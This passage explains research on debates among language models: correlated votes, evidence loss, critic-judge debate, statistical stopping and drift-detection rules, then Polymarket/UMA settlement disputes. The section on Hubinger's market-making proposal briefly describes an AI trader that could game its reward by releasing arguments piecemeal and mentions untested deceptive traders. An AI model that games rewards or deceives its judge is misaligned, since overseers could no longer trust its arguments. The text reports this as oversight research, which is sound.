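Meanwhile, the models' answers become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. Liu and colleagues derive the same formula for voters that Srinivasan and colleagues use for experts with shared information. By this formula, five voters whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent voters. Accuracy should therefore rise at first and then fall, as it did on three of their four mathematics tests.

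Liu and colleagues tried to improve the critique by showing a model two of its own conflicting solutions to a problem and rewarding it for reaching the correct answer. After ordinary training on the same problems, one round of debate among five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed average accuracy from 54.2% to 53.6%. After the new training, a round of debate raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.6%. A smaller model benefited less from the new training, gaining 1.7 points from a round of debate, compared with 0.8 after ordinary training.

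Some debates can be skipped. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) have a lead model answer first and consult others only if it assigned low probability to parts of its answer. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on a mathematics benchmark, this method was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven answers and 74.8% for a debate among three models. It also used less than a tenth as much text as the debate. The design does not meet the conditions of Choi and colleagues' theorem, but that alone does not make the rounds useful. Yoa and colleagues have to assume that a lead model becomes more accurate when it sees another model's correct answer.

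### When the models have read different things

The copies in these experiments all received the same question. In a real deliberation about the bridge, one model might have the steel supplier's letters and another the inspection reports, so each could share information the other lacked.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, create such differences on purpose. Their system, InfoDelphi, divides up to 20 documents about a forecasting question among three copies of GPT-5.4 mini. All three read the most relevant half, and each also gets its own share of the rest. Each copy makes a forecast and gives its reasons. The other two then receive these reasons and any documents cited in them, but not the probability. Each copy then forecasts again, and the software averages the three new probabilities and pulls the result towards 30%, because the models tend to overrate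 the chance of "yes".

The table shows Brier scores on 250 Polymarket questions and 231 questions from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark.

| Method | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with all documents shared | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Constant forecast at the overall share of "yes" answers | 0.178 | 0.229 |
| InfoDelphi before the final adjustment | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| InfoDelphi | 0.158 | 0.201 |

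InfoDelphi scored 13% and 18% better on the two sets than ordinary debate, the strongest of nine rival methods. Without the final adjustment, which has nothing to do with debate, the improvement is about 9% on both sets. Ordinary debate is also a weak baseline, since it did worse than the constant forecast.

The second round contributed little. When Li and colleagues stopped after the first, the unadjusted Polymarket score was 0.170 instead of 0.165, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing the documents mattered more, but only on FutureX. When all three copies read everything but still hid their probabilities, they scored 0.165 on Polymarket, as good as with divided documents, and 0.243 on FutureX, no better than ordinary debate. Hiding the probabilities was enough on Polymarket, perhaps because it stopped the copies from drifting towards each other's figures.

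Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, also compared giving models the same information with dividing it among them, but found no advantage in dividing it. Models in groups of three forecast 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament, saw each other's probabilities and reasons, and revised once. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others of three copies of one model. The score is log loss, the average of the −ln(p) error that Galanis used for the AI traders, so lower scores are better.

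| Group | Information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. It is also small, equivalent to raising a typical probability for the actual outcome from 61% to 62%. The lack of improvement among copies is what one would expect from Choi and colleagues' theorem.

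The experiment is a poor test of pooling evidence, because the evidence was of little use. Schneider and Schramm had a model condense comments by Metaculus forecasters into short pieces of information. Even before any discussion, models that received these pieces did not forecast better than models that received none by a statistically significant margin.

Useful evidence can also disappear during a discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background of 1,044 news issues and 710 moral dilemmas into single facts and marked as critical those that could change someone's judgment. Each model received some of the facts and an assigned position, then discussed the issue with the others for three rounds. When GPT-4.1 models discussed news in groups where every model read all the others' messages, the share of critical facts that still appeared in at least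 one message fell to 66%, then 44%, then 32%. Models that went through three rounds without reading each other's messages lost only 19% of the critical facts, so the exchange caused most of the loss. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept more, 65% and 72% after three rounds.

The models agreed more as facts disappeared from their messages. Telling them to be stubborn preserved their disagreements but hardly any additional facts. Mixing GPT, Gemini and Qwen models helped more, preserving 60% of critical facts, compared with 36% for a mix of GPT versions. A model may still consider a fact that it leaves out of its message, but the other models, and an official who reads only the final messages, won't see it.

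Wan and colleagues also tested groups of models on clear-cut moral cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. The groups got 19% of them wrong. Wan and colleagues attribute the errors to the lost facts, but the assigned positions may also have contributed, since some models had to start by defending the wrong side.

These results differ largely because the models had different ways of passing on evidence. In InfoDelphi, the other models receive each cited document in full, so a careless summary does no lasting damage. In the discussions that Wan and colleagues studied, the models pass on only messages, and each round of rewriting can drop another detail. Schneider and Schramm's models had little useful evidence to share, and the small gain in mixed groups may come from models noticing each other's mistakes. The studies also measure different things, and a forecast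 can improve even when many facts are lost, if those facts matter little to the answer. For the bridge, the official should have the models attach the inspection reports they rely on instead of summarising them for each other.

### What a judge gains from the critic's first message

In a debate before a judge, the participants have different jobs, so the symmetry that the theorem relies on is absent. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model solve programming and logic problems. A second copy of the model, the critic, assessed whether the solution was right and gave reasons, and the two copies exchanged rebuttals. A weaker model then judged the solution. For comparison, the same judge also assessed the solution when the first copy defended it without a critic.

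The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion | 1.4 |
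| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | −0.2 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the scores did not change significantly, and 94 to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same.

One programming problem shows why a single message can be enough. The program had to build a tree, a branching network of points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposed solution accepted a total of 3 for a tree with three points. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic pointed out that the total for three points can never be below 5, the judge worked this out for itself and rejected the program, so a rebuttal could add little.

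Debate failed when the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, or when the judge didn't check what the critic said. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters, replied that the code handled zero separately, which it did not. This judge did its own checking in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the problem and the solution, but in only 31% after a full debate. The critic's presence seems to have made the judge less likely to check for itself.

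Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the tasks let objections be tested immediately. Some objections about the bridge can be tested that way too, such as a claim that a safety certificate expires in May. Others, such as a claim that the contractor usually runs late, would take longer to settle, so a reply from the other side might be worth hearing. Elasky and colleagues add that rebuttals could still be useful for training models, though they did not test this.

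### Reports that arrive between rounds

In all of these experiments, the evidence existed before the first round. A document that one InfoDelphi copy cites is new to the other copies in the second round, but the group already had it. Wan and colleagues note that their method does not yet cover searching for new evidence during a discussion. The finding that rebuttals add nothing therefore applies to debates in which no new evidence arrives between the opening message and the verdict. These studies do not show how much another round would help if, for example, an inspection report arrived after the critic had spoken.

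They also leave open whether models that have already debated would respond strongly enough to such a report. The counting model of Choi and colleagues suggests that they might not. Suppose a bad report adds a weight of 5 to "no". If the five copies receive it before they debate, their belief in "yes" falls from 0.6 to 3/10, or 0.30. If they receive it after five rounds in which belief has stayed at 0.6, each copy has already counted 25 answers as if they were evidence, and has a weight of 18 on "yes" and 12 on "no". The same report then lowers its belief only to 18/35, or about 0.51.

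Real language models do not keep such counts, so this is only a prediction. The official could test it by giving the report to the models that have been debating and to fresh copies that receive all the documents at once. If the debaters repeatedly change their answers less than the fresh copies do, earlier rounds have made them less responsive to new evidence, and it would be better to restart the debate whenever an important report comes in.

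## Rules for stopping an AI debate

The official pays for every round of a debate, and extra rounds often don't make the answer more accurate. She should choose a stopping rule before the debate starts, so that nobody can end the debate when it suits them. The main rules differ in what they measure.

| Rule | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | Nothing about the debate itself | Easy questions get too many rounds and hard ones may get too few |
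| Unanimity | Whether all models give the same answer | They may all be wrong |
| Stability | Whether the answers have stopped changing | Evidence may remain unused |
| Statistical evidence | How much better the rounds so far fit a settled debate than an unsettled one | Models that read each other tend to repeat themselves |
| Value of another query | Whether more information could improve the decision | Somebody has to guess what the query would reveal |

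Whether a debate looks stable depends on whether one tracks the vote tally or each model's answer. If one model says "yes", another says "no", and both switch in every round, the tally stays at one vote each. *HCP-MAD* (2026) treats such swapping as a sign that more rounds between the two models are useless, and passes the question to a different procedure.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that chooses between two explanations of a series of observations and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For a debate, the explanations could be that the models have settled on an answer or that they have not. After each round, the test adds to a running total the logarithm of

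P(observation if settled) / P(observation if unsettled).

Let α be the acceptable chance of calling an unsettled debate settled, and β the acceptable chance of calling a settled one unsettled. The debate counts as settled when the total reaches log((1 − β)/α) and as unsettled when it falls to log(β/(1 − α)). It continues while the total is between these thresholds. If α and β are both 5%, the thresholds are ±log 19, or about ±2.94.

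Suppose the models agree in 80% of rounds once a debate is settled and in 40% of rounds before that. Each agreement is twice as likely in a settled debate, so it adds log 2, or 0.69. Four agreements in a row total 2.77, just short of the threshold, and a fifth raises the total to 3.47 and ends the debate. A disagreement is three times as likely in an unsettled debate, so it subtracts log 3, or 1.10, and three disagreements in a row also end the debate.

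The test calls a debate settled only after a series of rounds that is at least 19 times as likely in a settled debate as in an unsettled one. In a settled debate, the probabilities of all such series add up to at most 1. The chance that the test wrongly calls an unsettled debate settled is therefore at most 1/19, or about 5%.

This guarantee covers consensus but not truth. If every model gives the same wrong answer in every round, for example that a valid safety certificate has expired, the test will correctly show that the debate has settled.

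Even the guarantee about consensus requires independent rounds. If rounds two to five only repeat the first, five agreements contain no more evidence than one, and the total should be 0.69 instead of 3.47. Newer tests let someone check the evidence as often as they like. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains them using a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at fair odds. If she starts with $1 and the hypothesis is true, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. But setting fair odds on the next message requires knowing how likely that message is, given the whole debate so far. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes building such a test for deliberating language models as an open problem.

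### Wald's test in real debates

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used Wald's test to stop debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each round, Claude Opus 4.6 also acted as judge and scored the models' agreement from 0 to 1. Debates ran for at most eight rounds. Using 40 separate questions per benchmark, Morandi calibrated the test on debates that had ended with right and wrong answers, rather than on settled and unsettled debates. The test could therefore have helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones if the two groups' scores had differed.

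| Benchmark | Procedure | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Vote without debate | 99.0% | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K | Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.1 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | Vote without debate | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
| MMLU | Wald's test | 94.2% | 32 |

On arithmetic, the test stopped after an average of 1.01 rounds. On MMLU, 99.5% of the debates ran to the eight-round limit. The judge's score there averaged 0.93 in calibration debates that ended with the right answer and 0.95 in those that ended with a wrong one, so the test could not use it to tell them apart. Morandi points out that the calibration questions alone reveal this problem, before running the eight-round debates. No difference in accuracy within either benchmark is statistically significant, and a vote without debate was cheapest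 on both.

The calibration is based on very few errors. If the models answer 99% of arithmetic questions correctly, 40 questions will on average produce less than one debate that ends in a wrong answer.

In simulations, Morandi also tried a stability rule that stopped a debate once the score changed by no more than 0.05 between rounds. The rule classified debates no better than chance. However, the simulated scores varied independently around a constant average, so two similar scores in a row could only be due to chance. When the simulated rounds were strongly correlated, the error rates of Wald's test rose from under 2% to about 7%, above the 5% target.

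### Unanimous and wrong

Unanimity usually comes early. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models debate exam questions with ten answer options, in eight subjects, for four rounds. Debates that became unanimous did so after an average of 1.4 to 1.8 rounds, depending on the subject. Answers that were unanimous before the last round were right 95% of the time in mathematics but only 68% in law.

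The models ended up unanimously wrong on 24% of the 1,963 questions where they disagreed at first, and on about 5% of the 2,195 where they agreed from the start. Questions that divide the models are probably harder, which would explain at least part of the difference. Even so, the official has more reason to trust a unanimous answer if the models reached it before reading each other's responses.

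Wang and colleagues used a statistical method called conformal prediction to catch cases where the models agree on a wrong answer. They averaged the models' probabilities for each option. They then used half of the questions, with known answers, to find a cut-off that the right option's average exceeds about 95% of the time. For a new question, the system keeps every option above the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the system acts on that answer, and otherwise a person decides.

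In mathematics the final cut-off was 26%, and usually only one option remained. In law the models often gave the right option almost no probability, so the cut-off had to be 0.3%. That left about seven of the ten options on average.

After the last round, the method left several options open for 82% of the 586 unanimous wrong answers and 32% of the 3,434 unanimous right ones, so a person would have to review about 2.3 correct answers for every error caught. The amount of human review varies greatly by subject. When the system acted as soon as a single option remained, it still sent 94% of law questions to people. It sent them almost no mathematics questions, but the final check flagged only four of the 35 unanimous wrong answers in that subject.

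A much simpler rule did about as well. It calls in a person whenever the top option's average probability is below 95%. This caught 79% of the wrong agreements and flagged 27% of the right ones. The conformal method also gives the reviewer a list of plausible options and guarantees that the list includes the right one for at least 95% of questions.

This guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance. If a system stops as soon as one option remains, its choice of round depends on how short the list is, and sometimes the list is short because the right option has just dropped off. To account for this, *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) divides the permitted chance of failure among the rounds, so that its bounds hold in all of them at once. Dividing 5% equally among four rounds leaves 1.25% for each. With bounds this strict, the system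 will probably refer more questions to people.

### Whether early agreement lasts

An official who stops a debate at the first agreement may worry that the debaters would have disagreed again a round later. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Completing Missing Annotation*. Two copies of Llama 3.3 started on opposite sides and debated whether a passage supports the answer to a search query. The researchers took 651 debates that had reached agreement in the first round and continued them to the fifth.

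| Round | Still in agreement | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 96.0% | 5.1% |

Nearly all the agreements lasted, but waiting did not make them more reliable. Ban and colleagues conclude that going beyond two rounds risks adding wrong agreements. The evidence is thin because the dip in round two amounts to about eight debates.

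In normal use, their system stops at the first agreement and asks people only about cases that remain disputed after two rounds. Only 3.5% of cases went to people, so human review cost little. They spent about $506 on human work to label 116,622 passages for a new benchmark. The debates also helped the reviewers, who were 92.0% accurate with the models' arguments and 87.3% accurate without them. But nobody reviews the cases where the models agree on a wrong answer.

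### When another query is worth its cost

None of the rules so far depends on what the official will do with the answer. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that software coordinating several AI models should query another model only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

Suppose ferries cost $40,000, and a late bridge without ferries would cost the city $100,000. At a 30% chance of delay, going without ferries has an expected cost of $30,000, so the official would not hire them. For $50, another model could check the steel supplier's letters. The check has a 1/3 chance of raising her estimate of the chance of delay to 60%, and a 2/3 chance of lowering it to 15%. After the bad result, she would hire ferries for $40,000 instead of facing an expected loss of $60,000. The check has a one-in-three chance of saving the city an expected $20,000, so it is worth about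 $6,700.

Now suppose the chance of delay is 5%, and the check could only move it to 2% or 20%. She would do without ferries in either case, so the check is worth nothing to her. The models might still disagree, and a unanimity rule would then prolong the debate with rounds that cannot affect her decision.

The calculation depends on a good estimate of what a query will reveal. Papamarkou and colleagues warn that repeated queries give correlated answers, which would make the next query look more valuable than it is. They recommend giving these answers less weight, but they present design sketches, not experiments.

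A rule that looks only one query ahead can also end a debate too soon. In the earlier example, two firms each chose a bolt pattern without telling the other. Learning one firm's pattern leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so neither query seems worth making, although the two together would show whether the patterns match. Papamarkou and colleagues list finding efficient ways to look several queries ahead as an open problem.

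### Reopening a closed judgment

If the answer can change, the statistical guarantees no longer hold. Wald's test assumes that the same explanation is true in every round. Suppose five agreements that the crane is working have brought the total to 3.47, and then the crane breaks. The old agreements still count, so it takes four disagreements to bring the total below zero. The conformal guarantee assumes that a new question is like a random draw from the calibration questions, so a change in the models or in the kind of question can invalidate the guarantee.

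A question with a fixed answer can need reopening too. Even if a debate in April properly weighs all the available evidence and concludes that the bridge will open by 30 June, a failed weld in May could be a reason to reopen the question.

The CUSUM ("cumulative sum") rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is a standard way to detect such changes. Suppose that, after the verdict, a fresh copy of a model reads each day's documents and reports whether they contradict the verdict. It reports a contradiction on 10% of days while the verdict is sound and on 40% once the verdict is out of date. Each day with a contradiction adds log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, to a running total, and each day without one adds log(0.6/0.9), or −0.41. If the total would fall below zero, the rule sets it to zero. The official reopens the question when the total reaches 3.

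| Day | Contradiction? | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.39 |
| 3 | No | 0.98 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.37 |
| 5 | Yes | 3.75 (reopen) |

The reset stops a long quiet period from hiding a change. Without it, the total would stand at −8.1 after 20 quiet days and would need nine contradictions in a row to reach 3. With the reset, three are enough. If the days are independent, this rule raises a false alarm about once in 190 days on average and takes nine or ten days to detect a real change. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer and detection slower.

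The rule works poorly when the change is smaller than expected. If contradictions rise only to 20% of days, the total still falls by 0.05 on an average day, so it keeps returning to zero and the alarm may come very late. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to retire conclusions that AI agents have stored for reuse, discusses this case. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), one version of CUSUM detected only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one language model and 1 of 18 with another.

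An alarm can also mean that the checking model has changed, perhaps because its developer updated it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the checker regularly re-score a fixed set of old cases that people have labelled. If its scores on these cases shift, the checker has changed. This precaution seems worthwhile, because a simpler monitor in the same paper raised alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

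For the official, an alarm should lead to a new debate before any new verdict. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI judges in medicine. It proposes using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge, and holding a review whenever the chart's running total crosses the threshold.

### Allowing only evidence to change the verdict

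A designer can try to prevent churn instead of watching for it, by letting only evidence change the models' recorded beliefs. In Huang, Cai and colleagues' *SMADE-IE* (2026), a separate program scores how well a text supports each side's argument. The decision to stop depends on whether the resulting confidence is stable and clearly favours one side.

*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes a stricter design. Before the debate, its designers publish a contract that lists which kinds of evidence may change a belief and by how much. Software called a router stores each model's official probabilities, checks new evidence, makes any change the contract permits and logs the evidence that justified it.

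In Alqithami's worked example, applied here to the bridge, a model's official probability of a June opening is 0.60. Another model outputs the claim that everyone expects a delay, without citing evidence. The contract then moves the probability a tenth of the way towards 0.5, to 0.59. An argument without evidence can lower the model's confidence this way but not reverse its answer. When a verified inspection report contradicts a June opening, the contract divides the odds by four, and the probability falls to 0.59/(0.59 + 4 × 0.41), or about 0.265.

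Under such a contract, the official can end the debate when no new evidence is coming in, because further rounds cannot reverse any model's answer. She should not let it continue, since ten rounds without evidence would shrink a probability of 0.60 to about 0.53. The contract also has to reject old or repeated evidence, because under the example's simple rule, sending the same report again would lower the probability from 0.265 to 0.08.

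The main objection is that genuine evidence can be labeled incorrectly. A signature proves that a report came from the inspector, but somebody still has to decide whether the report contradicts a June opening. In a test on 200 scientific claims, models were right 53.0% of the time under a contract and 49.0% without one. The contract led to 20 helpful changes of answer and 12 harmful ones, so the gain could be due to chance. Models that simply received the retrieved passages were right 61.5% of the time.

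A contract can also block good reasoning. The critic who noticed that a program accepted an impossible total offered an argument but no new document. Under a contract, that argument could change the verdict only if someone turned it into evidence, for example by running the program on that input.

### Stopping when no argument moves the judge

Evan Hubinger took the opposite approach in 2020, in *AI safety via market making*. His proposal allows any argument and aims to reach the point where no further argument would change the judge's mind. One model, the market maker, predicts what the judge will think at the end. A second model, the trader, produces the argument that will move that prediction most. The two repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.

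Suppose the market maker predicts that the official will end up at 70%. The trader produces a letter about late steel, and the prediction drops to 40%. The trader then shows that the letter concerns a different bridge, and the prediction returns to 70%. Training rewards the market maker for predicting the final opinion, so it should learn not to react to the letter. After training, the developers keep the market maker and discard the trader.

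The trader must consider only the effect of its current argument. If it planned ahead, it could collect more reward by releasing information in small pieces, much as Kyle's insider spreads out his trades.

Hubinger acknowledges the serious objection that people may find some false arguments more convincing than any true one. The official would then settle on a wrong answer. He hopes that cross-examination would help, by rewarding the trader for exposing lies in its own earlier arguments. There may also be no stopping point, if for every answer some argument can still move her away from it.

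Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version without the training. The same language model played both roles, and the exchange ended after ten predictions or once the last three were within 0.2 of each other. For the Qwen3 models, accuracy on five tests rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points compared with the model's first answer. For the GPT models, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7. The researchers did not test deceptive traders.

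Their stopping rule is also loose. It counts predictions of 0.41, 0.50 and 0.60 as an equilibrium, although the verdict has changed from "no" to "yes" and the predictions may still be rising. Even with a tighter limit, the official could rely on the result only as a judgment of the arguments available at the time. The market maker cannot account for an inspection that has not happened yet, so a surprising inspection report would be a reason to start again.

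## Polymarket disputes in which evidence arrived after the deadline

Suppose traders are betting on whether a bridge will open by 30 June. On the morning of 1 July, nobody has reported that it is open, and traders price "yes" at 10 cents. Then the city publishes a traffic log showing that the first cars crossed at 11 p.m. on 30 June. The contract's value now depends on whether its rules count what happened by the deadline or only what people could confirm by then. Traders on Polymarket argued over this in June 2026, when a company disclosed a sale the day after a contract's deadline.

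### How Polymarket settles a question

Polymarket leaves most of its rulings to UMA, a blockchain-based system in which owners of a digital token vote on disputed answers. According to Polymarket, somebody first proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer becomes final and each winning share pays $1. A first dispute starts a new round with a second proposal, and only a second dispute leads to a vote. UMA says the extra round keeps one person's mistake from forcing a vote. UMA accepts proposals only from people on an approved list, and its developer, Risk Labs, can extend the two hours for difficult questions.

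Polymarket allows 24 to 48 hours for debate and about 48 for the vote, and expects a disputed question to take four to six days in all. Voters must first deposit ("stake") their tokens. UMA says they then submit secret votes during one 24-hour period and reveal them during the next. An answer wins if it receives at least 65% of all staked tokens. Anyone who votes against the majority, or doesn't vote, loses part of their deposit to the majority. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the loss was 0.1% per vote when the current system started in 2023, so a voter with 100,000 staked tokens would lose 100.

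These payments reward voters for predicting the majority. If voters expect each other to vote for the truth, each does best by voting honestly. But a voter who expects the others to follow an instruction from Polymarket does best by following it too, even if she reads the contract differently.

Voters can also decide that a proposal came too early. UMA (2025) gives the example of a basketball game that ends at 10:04 p.m. A proposal made at 10:03 fails, and the proposer loses the bond, even if the answer proves right. The market then stays open for another proposal. According to UMA's *Voter Guide*, voters should judge a question as of its timestamp, so UMA's own cut-off for evidence depends on when an answer is requested, which may be hours or days after the contract's deadline.

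### Strategy's 32 bitcoins

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, owned about 844,000 bitcoins in May 2026 and had not disclosed a sale since December 2022. Polymarket listed contracts on whether the company would sell any by various dates. Cross's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes the rule that "Yes" wins if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET on the date specified". The rule named information from the company and blockchain data as the main evidence, with credible news reports as a backup.

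According to Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the company sold 32 bitcoins for $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. The figures cover the period up to 4 p.m. Eastern time on 31 May, so the sale was complete almost eight hours before the deadline for that day's contract. But Strategy did not file the report until 1 June.

The Block's *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026) appeared at 8:09 that morning. Galaxy (2026), a financial firm that held "Yes" shares, reported that the price of "Yes" rose from about 10 cents to 80 and that one participant bought about 700,000 shares at around 76 cents. At 1 p.m. Polymarket added a clarification to the contract's page, saying that none of the permitted sources had confirmed a sale in time and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price fell below one cent within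 seconds.

Galaxy places the first proposal of "No" after the clarification, but Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) places it before anyone had noticed the filing. Traders had also disputed a second "No" proposal by early 2 June, according to The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The token holders' vote ended on 3 June, again with "No".

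That was faster than the usual four to six days. UMA's voting rounds start at midnight UTC, last 48 hours and include only disputes that are at least four hours old. For the vote to end on 3 June, voting must have opened at 8 p.m. Eastern time on 1 June, so the second dispute must have come by about 4 p.m. that day, three hours after the clarification.

After the filing nobody seriously doubted the sale, so a price of 80 cents meant traders saw about an 80% chance that a sale disclosed late would count. If they had given that the same chance before the filing, the earlier price of 10 cents implied a 12.5% chance that Strategy had sold (0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10).

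The price moved from 0.10 to 0.80 to 0.01, a total movement (the sum of squared changes) of about 1.11, while the starting uncertainty was only 0.09. By Augenblick and Rabin's identity, a rational forecast that starts at 10% has at most about an 8% chance of moving this much. More than half of the movement followed the clarification, which contained no news about what Strategy had done. Someone who used the price as a forecast of the sale would have seen a confident forecast and then a wrong one.

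### Finality against accuracy

The "Yes" traders relied on the contract's wording, which set a deadline for the sale but not for its disclosure. The rule also named Strategy as a main source, and Strategy's filing dates the sale to May. Polymarket's documentation says that clarifications cannot change the fundamental intent of a question. Galaxy regards the clarification in this dispute as a retroactive rule change. That reading is plausible, although Galaxy had money on "Yes".

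One of them, a trader called willo2 who reported losing $500,000, made the weaker argument that the market would have closed on 31 May if Polymarket had required confirmation by then. But trading on Polymarket stops only when an answer becomes final, so the market would have stayed open past its deadline under either reading.

The "No" traders could point out that none of the permitted sources had shown a sale by the deadline. A few days earlier, willo2 had noticed Strategy moving about $30 million of bitcoin to a wallet at the exchange Coinbase, but the transfer did not show that a sale had taken place, and the company sold less than a tenth of that amount. Galaxy accepts that one can argue in good faith that a market should not settle on information nobody had at the deadline, but objects that the original rule did not contain this condition.

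Without Polymarket's clarification, voters probably could have counted the filing under UMA's general guidance, because Strategy published it before the second "No" proposal. They could in theory have rejected the clarification, but according to Galaxy, voters treat Polymarket's clarifications as binding and have never overturned one. That is to be expected, since voting with the minority carries a penalty.

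If a market counts only confirmation that arrives by the deadline, later news cannot change the answer, and the market can pay almost at once. But the contract then settles a different question from the one its title suggests. Strategy reported all its trades from 26 to 31 May together on 1 June. A sale in those six days could count only if the company announced it early or somebody proved it from blockchain data, so for most purposes the contract stopped covering new sales several days before its deadline.

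A rule that counts what happened would have given the accurate answer here after a delay of less than a day. In other cases, a company might admit to a sale years later, so somebody still has to decide when a lack of evidence is enough for "No". Even under this rule, a quick proposal can lead to the wrong result. A "No" proposed just after midnight on 1 June and left undisputed for two hours would have become final about six hours before the news appeared.

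The simplest compromise is to write two dates into the contract, one for the event and a later one for the evidence. The official could require the bridge to open by 30 June, with credible evidence of the opening by 7 July. At 5% annual interest, holding $1 million for the extra week costs about $960. If a dollar paid to the wrong trader counts as a dollar lost, the wait is worthwhile when it prevents at least one wrong settlement in roughly a thousand such contracts.

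A contract could also pay out at the price from just before the late evidence appeared. Because a rational price is a martingale, people who already held shares would on average receive what those shares would have been worth. Nobody could profit from buying after the news. But traders who had correctly predicted the sale would get only 10 cents a share, and everybody would have a reason to manipulate the price shortly before the moment that sets the payout.

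| Rule for the 31 May contract | Payment per "Yes" share | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sale and confirmation by 31 May | $0 | Misses sales shortly before the deadline |
| Sale by 31 May, evidence by 7 June | $1 | Delays payment by a week |
| Sale by 31 May, evidence at any time | $1 | "No" is never quite safe |
| Last price before the filing | About $0.10 | Pays little for a correct prediction |

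Naming a single source also makes settlement quick, but any errors in that source carry over into the settlement. Protos describes an earlier Polymarket contract on whether the US Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity-related contracts. The rules named a tracking website, which showed more than $3 billion in cuts, but that figure was based on false claims by the department. Waiting longer for evidence would have helped only if the rules had let voters look beyond the website.

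The other contracts in the series, for 30 June and 31 December, paid "Yes" without a dispute because Strategy had made the sale and disclosed it in its filing before those dates. On 3 July, two holders of "Yes" shares in the May contract sued Polymarket in New York for breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They allege that Polymarket added the confirmation requirement afterwards, and they are seeking $1 a share.

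### A dispute over the word "permanent"

Two weeks after the vote on Strategy, traders were arguing about a contract on peace between the US and Iran. In this case everybody knew in time that the two governments had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the contract was in dispute by 15 June with $345 million at stake, and that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power.

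A later deadline for evidence would not have resolved this, because no number of weeks without fighting can prove that a peace is permanent, although new fighting could show that it was not. The contract needed a definition that voters could check by a given day, such as a signed treaty with no expiry date. People had a similar argument in 2025 over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a "suit". Everyone could see photographs of the outfit, but people still proposed and disputed both answers before UMA's voters settled on "No".

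The official's bridge contract could fail in both ways. An evidence deadline of 7 July would settle whether a late announcement counts, but not whether the bridge counts as open when only one bus lane is in use.

### Language models as arbiters

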